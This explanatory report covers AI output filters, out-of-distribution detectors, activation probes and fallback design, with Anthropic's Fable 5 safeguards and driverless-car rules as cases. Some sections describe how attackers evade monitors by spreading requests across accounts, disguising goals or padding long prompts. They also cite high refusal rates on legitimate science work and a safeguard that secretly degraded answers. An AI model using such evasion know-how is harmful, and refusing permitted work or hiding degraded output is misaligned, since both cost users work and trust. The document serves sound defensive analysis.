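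The blogger thezvi defends the broad filter in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Thezvi argues that users who lose Fable in 5% of cases should compare that with having only the weaker Opus model, because Anthropic would not have released Mythos to everyone. This is a good answer for most users, who get a better model for nearly all their work. It is a poor answer for a toxicologist, who gets the weaker model for most serious questions and may pay for a subscription before finding this out.

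### A flag after 27 turns

A filter can catch almost every attack but catch it late. Anthropic tested Fable 5's hacking safeguards on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%), but only after an average of 27 turns. A turn is one step in the model's work, and each run could last up to 300 turns.

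How much harm the filter prevents depends on what the model has produced before it is flagged. In 27 turns, the model might only have read code and reproduced a crash, which a defender would also do, or it might have finished most of the difficult work. Some flags may also come much later than the average. The benchmark gives the model its goal openly, so an attacker who disguised the goal might get further before the filter reacted.

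Some delay is probably unavoidable, because the opening steps of an attack can look like ordinary debugging. A filter strict enough to block them at once would also stop many honest programmers, perhaps including the hospital's administrator. But the attacker keeps everything the model delivered before the flag, and can continue the job by hand or with an open model. The same problem affects measurements by Cunningham and colleagues. In one test, they count an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point, which they acknowledge may understate how often attacks succeed.

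Developers should report how much of a task the model completed before the filter flagged it, as well as the share of runs flagged. They can also reduce the damage from late flags by making the product wait for the filter's result before the model runs a program or sends anything over the internet. This would slow the product down, but only at those steps.

The three unflagged runs matter too, because attackers can try again. If each run had the same small chance of escaping the filter, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have roughly an even chance of at least one unflagged run. They would also trigger about 99 flags, so a company that watches for repeated flags on an account should have plenty of warning.

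### What a filter can't do

No classifier can reliably tell a security team from an attacker when both type the same request, and biology has the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. More training data won't help if the difference lies in who is asking, but the company can check the person. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company has expanded two programmes through which organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos. Checking people takes time, and a small hospital or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company.

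A filter also has trouble with harm that users spread over many requests. In September, one team of outside testers reported apparent breaks in Fable 5.1, most of which consisted of requests that the policy allowed individually. The team never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. Spreading the requests across accounts makes detection harder still, because a classifier that scores one conversation has no information about the others. Anthropic says companies copying its models through distillation often use thousands of fake accounts.

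Investigators need stored records to connect such accounts, but customers want privacy. In September Anthropic relaxed its 30-day storage rule, letting eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system was ready. Under that system, customers keep the records in their own cloud storage and by default carry out any human review themselves. An attack spread across several customers may be harder to notice if each reviews only its own records.

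*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient external filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Even a 99% capture rate applies only on the company's own servers, since a downloaded or stolen copy of the model can run without the filter.

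## Detecting inputs the system was not built for

The measured error rates of a filter, and of the model behind it, hold only for inputs like those used in testing. A neural network runs the same calculation on any input, and it often returns a confident answer to one unlike anything in its training. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave random noise to a network they had trained to recognise handwritten digits. On average, it assigned a 91% probability to the digit it picked. A medical model could be just as confident about a scan it should refer to a doctor.

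Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to flag inputs the system was not built for. A detector scores how familiar each input looks, and the product treats any input beyond a threshold as unfamiliar. Unlike a harm classifier, the detector needs no definition of harm, so in principle it can flag a problem that nobody anticipated.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Suppose the software firm tested its help-desk tool on error logs from office servers, and the hospital then connects an MRI scanner whose logs look completely different. A detector could pick up that difference in each new log.

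Traffic can also change without any single input looking strange. After a break-in at the hospital, questions about stolen passwords might rise from 1% of the tool's traffic to 30%. If the tool gets 2% of ordinary questions and 20% of security questions wrong, its overall error rate rises from about 2% to over 7%. A detector that examines inputs one at a time would miss this change because the firm had tested both kinds of question. To catch it, the firm has to compare the recent mix of questions with the mix it tested.

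An attacker can deliberately choose inputs that look familiar. A detector that catches every scanner log may still miss an instruction that someone has hidden in an ordinary log.

Some new kinds of input deserve a flag more than others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish covariate shift, in which an input looks different but the right answer stays the same, from semantic shift, in which none of the available answers is right. For a model that sorts cats from dogs, a cartoon of a cat is a covariate shift and an airplane is a semantic shift. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a model to handle covariate shift, for example by correctly reading images from another hospital's machine. A detector that flags all of these images interferes with that use.

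### How detectors score an input

The standard methods come from image classifiers. For each image, the network produces one raw number per label, called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits *f* into probabilities:

*p(k) = exp(f(k)) ÷ sum of exp(f(j)) over all labels j*

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as the familiarity score. Despite its 91% confidence on noise, the network was usually more confident still about real digits, and a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. The probability was therefore useful for ranking inputs even though it was badly wrong as a measure of confidence. The method did worse when unfamiliar inputs resembled familiar ones. With a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, it ranked newspaper words above blog words only 61%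 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Softmax also throws information away. Logits of 12 and 4 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 8 and 0, because only the difference between them matters. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps their overall size:

*E = −T · log(sum of exp(f(k) ÷ T) over all labels k)*

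Here *T* is a constant, which can be 1. Lower energy means a more familiar input. In the example, the energies are about −12 and −8, so the second input looks less familiar although the probabilities are identical. Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on six sets of unfamiliar images, each time setting the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. On average, 51% of the unfamiliar images also got through with softmax, compared with 33% with energy.

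A third method uses the network's features, the numbers in its internal layers from which it computes the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average features *μ(c)* of each class *c* in the training data, and a matrix *Σ* that describes how the features vary around those averages. An input with features *h* gets the score

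*M = largest value, over all classes c, of −(h − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(c))*

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, with a minus sign so that familiar inputs score higher. The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary inputs vary little. With a single feature that typically varies by one unit, an input three units from the average has a squared distance of 9. If the feature typically varies by three units, the squared distance is only 1.

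In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, a network trained on small photographs received images of house numbers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs, softmax detected 32% of the house numbers and the basic Mahalanobis score detected 55%. The full method detected 96%. It also altered each input slightly before scoring it and combined scores from several layers, so the distance formula accounts for less than half of the improvement over softmax. The method also detected most images altered by standard attacks on image classifiers.

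### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The 90% for noise and the 61% for blogs are AUROCs.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a product needs one. The false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95, is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose a product receives a million inputs, 1,000 of them unfamiliar, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 25%. The first row of the table shows the result.

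| Detector setting | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Missed | Ordinary inputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, flags 25% of ordinary inputs | 950 | 50 | About 250,000 | 0.4% |
| Catches 67%, flags 5% of ordinary inputs | 670 | 330 | About 50,000 | 1.3% |
| Catches 95%, flags 0.1% of ordinary inputs | 950 | 50 | About 1,000 | 49% |

Reviewing each flag in the first row for one minute would take one person more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one in a thousand ordinary inputs.

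The second row uses Liu and colleagues' average result for the energy score. They also report an "FPR95", but they treat ordinary inputs as the positive class, so their figure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary ones. Li and colleagues use the same convention. Anyone comparing detectors should check which convention each FPR95 figure follows.

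A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a company would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that read the internal activity of AI agents. One had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of its target cases when false positives were limited to 5%. With a 10% limit, it caught 74%, still short of the 80% the researchers had required in advance.

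### When the input is language

These methods don't fit language models well, because the models usually produce text and have no fixed list of labels over which to measure uncertainty. Defining familiar input is even harder. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that developers train these models on such broad collections of web text that the line between familiar and unfamiliar has blurred. Almost any subject may appear somewhere in the training data, and outsiders rarely know what the data contain. Yet the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that even very large models can be confidently wrong about rare cases and unfamiliar domains.

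A more practical approach is to define which inputs are familiar by the product's purpose. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a cooking recipe sent to a model trained to summarise news articles. A general chatbot should accept both recipes and news articles, but a company running a news service can reasonably treat the recipe as out of range.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to safety. They collected about 40,000 harmless prompts from public datasets and used three language models to turn each one into a list of numbers. Their detector checks whether a new prompt's nearest neighbours look like those of the harmless prompts, and it never trains on harmful examples. On one benchmark of offensive language, it caught 95% of the harmful examples while flagging 2% of safe prompts, compared with 53% for the best specialised safety model tested.

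That result probably overstates how well the method works. In several of these tests, the harmful examples are online comments while the safe ones are instructions to an assistant, so the detector could score well partly by picking up on the difference in format. It did much worse on harder tests, in which the harmful prompts are also requests to an assistant. It had to flag at least 58% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones in HarmBench, a standard collection.

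### Monitors that meet new traffic

The probes in the newest output filters have a related weakness, because developers train them on examples that may not resemble live traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Google's Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts. One common design missed 10% of these requests in short prompts but 88% in very long ones, such as those containing several software projects. This probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so hundreds of thousands of harmless words can outweigh a few harmful lines.

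To handle long prompts, Kramár and colleagues scored windows of ten tokens and kept the highest score. The probe they chose missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged about 1% of ordinary long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but multiplied the training cost by 22. Keeping the highest score can raise false alarms, because a long prompt has more windows that could trigger one. One variant missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The chosen probe also still missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of those that another model had disguised.

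Standard tests can hide such failures. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) demonstrated this with 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but only 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. The score probably fell because a probe can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Another classifier could tell from the model's activity which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Several standard remedies failed to close the gap.

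*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found the same kind of shortcut and a way to reduce it. Probes for planted instructions had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the usual test, but 0.87 against "clean twins", the same conversations without the planted instruction. Adding matched clean conversations to the training data raised the second figure to 0.98, at least in applications the probe had been trained on.

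Even small changes in the input can make probes less reliable. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typing errors disrupt probes that read the model's activity at a single word. The disturbance fades within a few words, so reading the activity slightly later fixes the problem. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another set, even with the same model. Describing the model's activity on each problem by its similarity to fixed reference examples raised the AUROC to 0.75.

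Some probes keep working when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe that detects when a model mixes up which fact belongs to which item. Without retraining, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested, whether the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material. Updating the model can also damage a probe, but *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that the damage depends on the type of update. One method of compressing a model typically changed the probe's AUROC by less than 0.01.

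A company has to test its monitor on each change it expects in the inputs. It can't learn much from a single average score or from one bad result on somebody else's probe.

### Can detection work in principle?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. The difficulty is that the training data contain only familiar examples. The method therefore can't adjust to how common unfamiliar inputs will be, or to what they will look like. Fang and colleagues show that learning is possible only if, for every share *α* of unfamiliar inputs,

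*lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs*

Suppose some inputs could come from either group. The right-hand side is zero, because a detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs. But any single detector must sometimes be wrong about the inputs the groups share, so the left-hand side is above zero and the condition fails. They also proved that detection can be impossible even when the groups don't overlap. Their later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to AUROC and concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

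The proofs do not rule out detectors that rely on assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection is learnable when every unfamiliar input lies at least some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept inputs within that distance of a known example and reject the rest. This works with enough examples, but nobody can say in advance how many are needed unless the familiar inputs occupy a limited region. The scanner's logs may well be that far from the office servers' logs, but a security team's request is no distance from an attacker's identical request, so Fang and colleagues' result applies in full to those requests.

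Li and colleagues object to the methods themselves. Softmax and energy scores come from a network that learned to choose between labels, so they reflect uncertainty about the label rather than unfamiliarity with the input. A photograph of two objects can leave the network uncertain even if it trained on many similar photographs, while the network may confidently label an airplane a dog if the airplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. Across 14 image models, when these scores accepted 95% of ordinary images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

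Mahalanobis distance has a similar flaw because the network learns only the features its original task requires. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training had not required separating dogs from cats, so their features overlapped and the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

They also reject the usual fixes. Combining the two types of score doesn't help when neither contains the necessary information. Training a network to be uncertain about sample outliers reduced its accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10%. Methods that measure the network's uncertainty about its own parameters get worse with more training data, because that uncertainty shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Larger models bring only slow improvement. Modelling the familiar data directly, as Ganguly and colleagues do, is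 open to the same objection, because how likely an input is among familiar data doesn't determine how likely it is to have come from somewhere else.

This is a strong reason not to trust a detector to catch anything new, but a detector based on an imperfect proxy can still be useful if a company tests it on the changes it cares about. Li and colleagues accept that extensive prior training generally helps, and that adding an "anything else" category can work when the outliers in training resemble those that arrive later. The software firm could collect logs from scanners, door locks and telephone systems before the hospital connects any of them. The same approach would work much less well for a driving system, which encounters a different unexpected situation each time.

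### Recording what the reviewer tested

For government review, the most useful range to compare new inputs against is the one the reviewer tested. If the reviewer records that range, the company can later show that people are using the product in ways the review did not cover.

| The reviewer records | The company later checks |
|---|---|
| The longest prompt tested | The share of prompts that are longer |
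| The languages tested | The share of traffic in other languages |
| The tools available to the model | Whether anyone has added a tool |
| The mix of subjects | How far each subject's share has changed |
| A sample of test inputs, where it is safe to share | The share of traffic that a detector scores as far from the sample |

The first four rows mostly need simple counting, so they avoid many of the problems with learned detectors. Publishing them would also reveal little about the tests. For example, a government could state that it tested English prompts of up to 10,000 tokens without disclosing any of its questions about weapons.

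Kramár and colleagues' results show why this would help. A reviewer who tested the weaker probe only on short prompts would have reported that it missed about 10% of attacks. If customers then began uploading whole software projects, the miss rate on those prompts could be closer to 88%. With the tested length on record, the company could see from its traffic statistics that prompts were now longer than those tested, before anyone exploited the gap.

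A departure from the range means only that the old evidence no longer covers current use, so someone has to collect new evidence. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) sets out a procedure for safety classifiers. When an alarm fires, the company records the new mix of traffic and has people label fresh examples in the same proportions. It then adjusts the probes that read the classifier, and accepts the change only if the adjusted probes catch nearly as much harm as before and block few additional harmless inputs. If no adjustment passes within a fixed budget, the company retrains the classifier itself. After a successful repair, the new mix becomes the reference for future alarms.

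If the reference began as the range a government tested, a company that updates it after every alarm could drift far from what the reviewer examined without triggering a large alarm. The company should also keep the original range and report how far inputs are from both.

### Harm that looks ordinary

An unfamiliarity detector is weakest against harmful requests that resemble normal use, such as a request for a phishing email that only mentions a deadline. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, Ganguly and colleagues' detector had to flag more than 80% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones. This result counts against their claim that attacks must, by definition, depart from natural language.

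Adding a second classifier helps in some cases. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) pairs the main safety classifier with a second one, called a canary, and an alarm for shifts in traffic. If the main classifier passes an input that the canary scores as almost certainly unsafe, the company treats it as a suspected attack. If both scores are low and traffic looks normal, the company lets the request through. In the paper's experiments, attacks designed against both classifiers at once still succeeded.

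## Choosing what the product does when a safeguard triggers

A filter or detector only flags a request. The company has to choose separately what the product does next, called the fallback, and a bad fallback can do more damage than the flagged request would have.

| Fallback | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Requests that are harmful whoever sends them | Honest users get nothing |
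| Answer with a weaker model | Mostly harmless requests that only the strongest model makes dangerous | The weaker model may be dangerous enough |
| Ask for clarification | Ambiguous requests, where a liar would gain little | Attackers can lie |
| Hand over to a person | Costly mistakes, if somebody qualified is free | People are slow and can fall behind |
| Pause an agent | A next step that nobody could undo | The job may be half done |
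| Stop safely | Machines that can't wait for a person | Stopping can itself be dangerous |

If the hospital's administrator asks the help-desk tool to "clear the old server", the tool should ask which server. Asking whether the administrator has permission would help much less, because the tool can't check the answer. In its audit of Mythos 5, Anthropic found the model slightly worse than Mythos Preview at resisting claims of authority it couldn't verify.

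### How many cases to hand over

A system that can decline some cases has a lower error rate on the rest, as long as it tends to decline those it would have got wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction, and call the share of cases the system handles its coverage.

Suppose a tool that reads medical scans makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 4%. It sends the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest to a doctor, and those include 24 of the 40 mistakes. The remaining 900 cases contain 16 mistakes, an error rate of about 1.8%.

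Patients need all 1,000 scans read correctly, though. If *c* is the coverage, *r* the error rate on the cases kept and *f* the fallback's error rate on the rest, then

*total error = c × r + (1 − c) × f*

If the doctor gets 10% of the difficult cases wrong, the total is 26 mistakes, or 2.6%. If the doctor gets 30% wrong, the total is 4.6%, which is worse than having no fallback. The break-even point is 24%, because the tool would have got 24 of those 100 cases wrong by itself. The company has to measure *f* on the cases it hands over, because a doctor who rarely misreads an ordinary scan may do much worse on the hardest ones.

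Handing over more cases can also make the total worse while the tool appears to improve. Suppose the next 100 cases contain only six mistakes:

| Cases handed over | Errors on the cases kept | Total errors if the fallback errs on 10% | Total errors if the fallback errs on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 7.0% |

A company that published only the errors on cases its tool handled would look better each time the tool handed more cases to a fallback. The tool should hand over a case only when it is more likely to be wrong than the fallback, by enough to justify the delay and expense. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a version of this rule in 1970, with a fixed penalty for each case a machine declines.

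### Fable's weaker substitute

When a safeguard triggers in Fable 5, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Its answers are usually worse, but Anthropic accepts this to withhold Fable 5's greater skill in hacking and biology. Users still get an answer, which Anthropic called "a far better experience than an outright refusal" when it launched Fable 5.

After the app announces a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model. The user can switch back, but the flagged text is still in the conversation and may trigger the filter again. Users can also turn off automatic switching. According to Anthropic, a flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the request or send it to a weaker model. Developers who set up fallback in the API can list up to three substitute models, which the API tries in order.

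Some kinds of work triggered switches far more often than the launch average of under 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, collects outside testers' experiences. Fable fell back to another model on about 8% of the tasks in one broad index and refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs. The testing company Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the refused questions and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures.

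Fallback also reduced Fable's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line programming. In Anthropic's own runs, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable 5 scored 84.3% after switching to Opus in about a fifth of trials. Fable users therefore lost about 70% of the underlying model's lead over Opus, while paying twice the price of Opus.

Because of these differences, a government test score for "Fable 5" could describe the strong model alone, the mix of strong and fallback models that customers get, or a product that leaves some questions unanswered. UK AISI's testing software lets evaluators specify the fallback model, and published results should include that setting.

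### The safeguard that users couldn't see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards applied to requests for help building frontier AI, such as help with the systems used to train large models. Fable still answered these requests, but the safeguard weakened the answers without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* quotes the methods named in the original system card, including rewriting the prompt, light retraining and steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction).

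Anthropic disclosed the policy, but only in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours and included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion".

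The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would openly switch to Opus 4.8 from that week, and that API users would get a reason for each refusal.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which Anthropic said let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

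Anthropic was right to reverse its decision, even though attackers learn from every visible block which wording to avoid, and the company warned that users might see more false positives as a result of the change. With the safeguard hidden, an engineer whose harmless question was wrongly flagged could have spent days looking for a fault in code that the product had weakened on purpose. The engineer would also have had no reason to complain, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding its false positives. An outside tester who got a poor result could not have told whether the model lacked the skill or the product was hiding it.

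Making the safeguard visible didn't settle whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. Willison would have preferred that Anthropic drop the category. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. He suggested instead that the leading lab agree not to use its top model for such work and that everyone else be allowed to.

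### When the weaker model is also capable

An attacker who is switched from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 loses much of the help, but not all of it. In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 flags for progress towards a working browser exploit, Opus 4.8 captured 40% of the available flags with safeguards off, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. These results are less reassuring than Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, which reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. Opus also has its own safeguards, which may block the request a second time.

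Switching a request to another model sometimes withholds nothing from the user. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable to find software flaws. Anthropic's new classifier passes such requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic confirmed could identify the same flaws.

Anthropic tries to withhold only what attackers can't get elsewhere. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero now because every scanner detects the flaw.

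The standard is reasonable for one company deciding about one request. But if every developer measures danger against what its rivals already offer, the level of skill they all consider acceptable can only rise. Open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro also raise it.

A company can also accidentally weaken its fallback by upgrading the substitute model. According to the June system card, flagged requests would go to "the most recent" Opus model. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and following that rule would have weakened the protection each time. Instead, it has kept Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking and moved only some subjects, such as biology, to Opus 5, which it considers less capable than Fable 5 at long projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries.

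According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both pass offensive hacking requests to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 passes sensitive biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 is therefore a fallback model that has its own fallback. A reviewer who wants to know what such a switch achieves has to test the model that ends up handling the request as well as the one that first received it.

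### Driverless cars, where regulators examine the fallback

When a safeguard triggers, a chatbot can stop answering, but a car travelling at 50 miles an hour still has to be controlled. Regulators of automated driving therefore assess the fallback, which is what the car does next, as part of the system.

The manufacturer of a self-driving car first specifies the roads, speeds, weather and times of day it built the system for, which engineers call the operational design domain. If the car leaves those conditions or a part fails, either a person takes over or the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely when the trip can't continue. Choosing where to stop is hard because a car that stops in its lane may block an ambulance, while one that pulls over has to keep driving with whatever fault made it stop.

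An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how specific such requirements can be. If the driver doesn't respond to the car's request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting a stopping manoeuvre, except in an emergency such as a severe failure.

The UN's vehicle forum went further on 24 June 2026, adopting what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The manufacturer must make a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), the manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, show that its virtual tests are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting how the cars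 perform on the road.

A related UN technical regulation separates systems that rely on a person to take over from those that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system that relies on a person must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks these documents, lists a May 2026 draft that replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this term in one table. The newer term is more accurate because a stop can reduce the danger without minimizing it.

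### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, and it misclassified the crash as one, so the taxi drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

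The pull-over manoeuvre worked as designed, but it was the wrong response because a person was under the car. Clearing the road might have been sensible after a real side impact, but here the only safe response was to stay still. The software could not reliably tell the two situations apart.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state said Cruise had not initially shown officials the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after similar collisions. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

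California has since rewritten its rules, and the state's motor vehicle department announced the new version on 28 April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A hearing paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee calls the changes the most significant since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. The changes cover data collection, remote operation and dealings with the emergency services. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, and officials can keep the cars out of an area during an emergency. Companies must also tell first responders how to remove a vehicle from the road, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless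 car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond.

These rules mostly help people deal with a car that has already stopped or misbehaved. A 30-second response would have come too late for the woman in San Francisco, because the dragging lasted only seconds. A safety case is more likely to catch that kind of mistake, provided the assessor asks what the fallback does when the car has misclassified the situation. Government reviewers of AI models could ask developers the same question.

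### Signs of a bad fallback

Silent degradation can happen without any secret policy. After a conversation falls back to a substitute model, the API can send later requests in it straight to the substitute for about an hour. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that these later answers carry no fallback marker, because no model refused on those turns. If the software firm's tool checks only for the marker, it would report the first switch to the hospital but not the later substitute answers. The tool should read the name of the answering model in every response. The firm should also track the substitute's error rate separately, since a small share of bad answers may not be noticeable in an overall average.

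Half-finished work is a greater danger with agents. If the help-desk tool shuts down a records system to install an update and the filter triggers before the restart, refusing to continue leaves the hospital without its records. If the filter interrupts Fable while it is streaming an answer, the substitute receives only the text written so far, and that text may not show which tools Fable had begun to use. Anthropic tells developers to remove unfinished tool requests before continuing, but this doesn't undo anything a tool has already done. The firm should run its checks before the shutdown, keep a separate record of completed steps, and give the tool a tested way to restore the system.

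Reviewer overload is easier to predict. Suppose the tool gets 2,000 requests a day and sends 10% of them to a person, who needs six minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 20 hours, so a single reviewer with an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes per request. If hurrying raised the reviewer's error rate from 10% to 30%, the fallback would do more harm than good, as in the scan example. A tired reviewer may also start approving everything if most flags turn out to be false alarms.

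Safeguards also tend to trigger together, because one event can confuse many systems. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Driverless cars from Waymo, another taxi company, sent its remote staff so many confirmation requests that replies were late, and stopped cars added to the congestion. Automated fallbacks can also run out of capacity. For example, Anthropic's API returns the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded.

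The firm therefore has to decide beforehand what happens when nobody is free to respond to a request. A request to delete records can wait until morning, but the hospital needs a phone number that somebody will answer at night for urgent requests, such as restarting the server that runs the emergency department.

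## Testing the safeguards and estimating what both layers achieve together

Testers have to try to get past a product's safeguards to learn how well they would hold up against a skilled attacker. A company's data on how often its filter triggers and how well its fallbacks work provide little evidence about this. Unlike in a capability test, testers leave the protections on, and they measure how much effort an attacker needs to get harmful help.

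*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that there is not yet an agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### Setting up the test

The nearest thing to a shared procedure is UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. It has five steps:

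1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and who might try to get past them.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep certain people out altogether, and some keep the other two kinds working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, such as the results of red-teaming.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough.

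UK AISI recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or check what the developer gathered.

The first step is easy to do badly. A rule against "malicious cyber attacks" is too vague to test because a tester can't tell which answers would break it. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted hacking-related requests into four groups. The filter should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing exploits, which honest professionals also do. It blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin. It is not meant to block benign work such as debugging and reading logs, so blocking the hospital administrator's question about the failing server would be an error.

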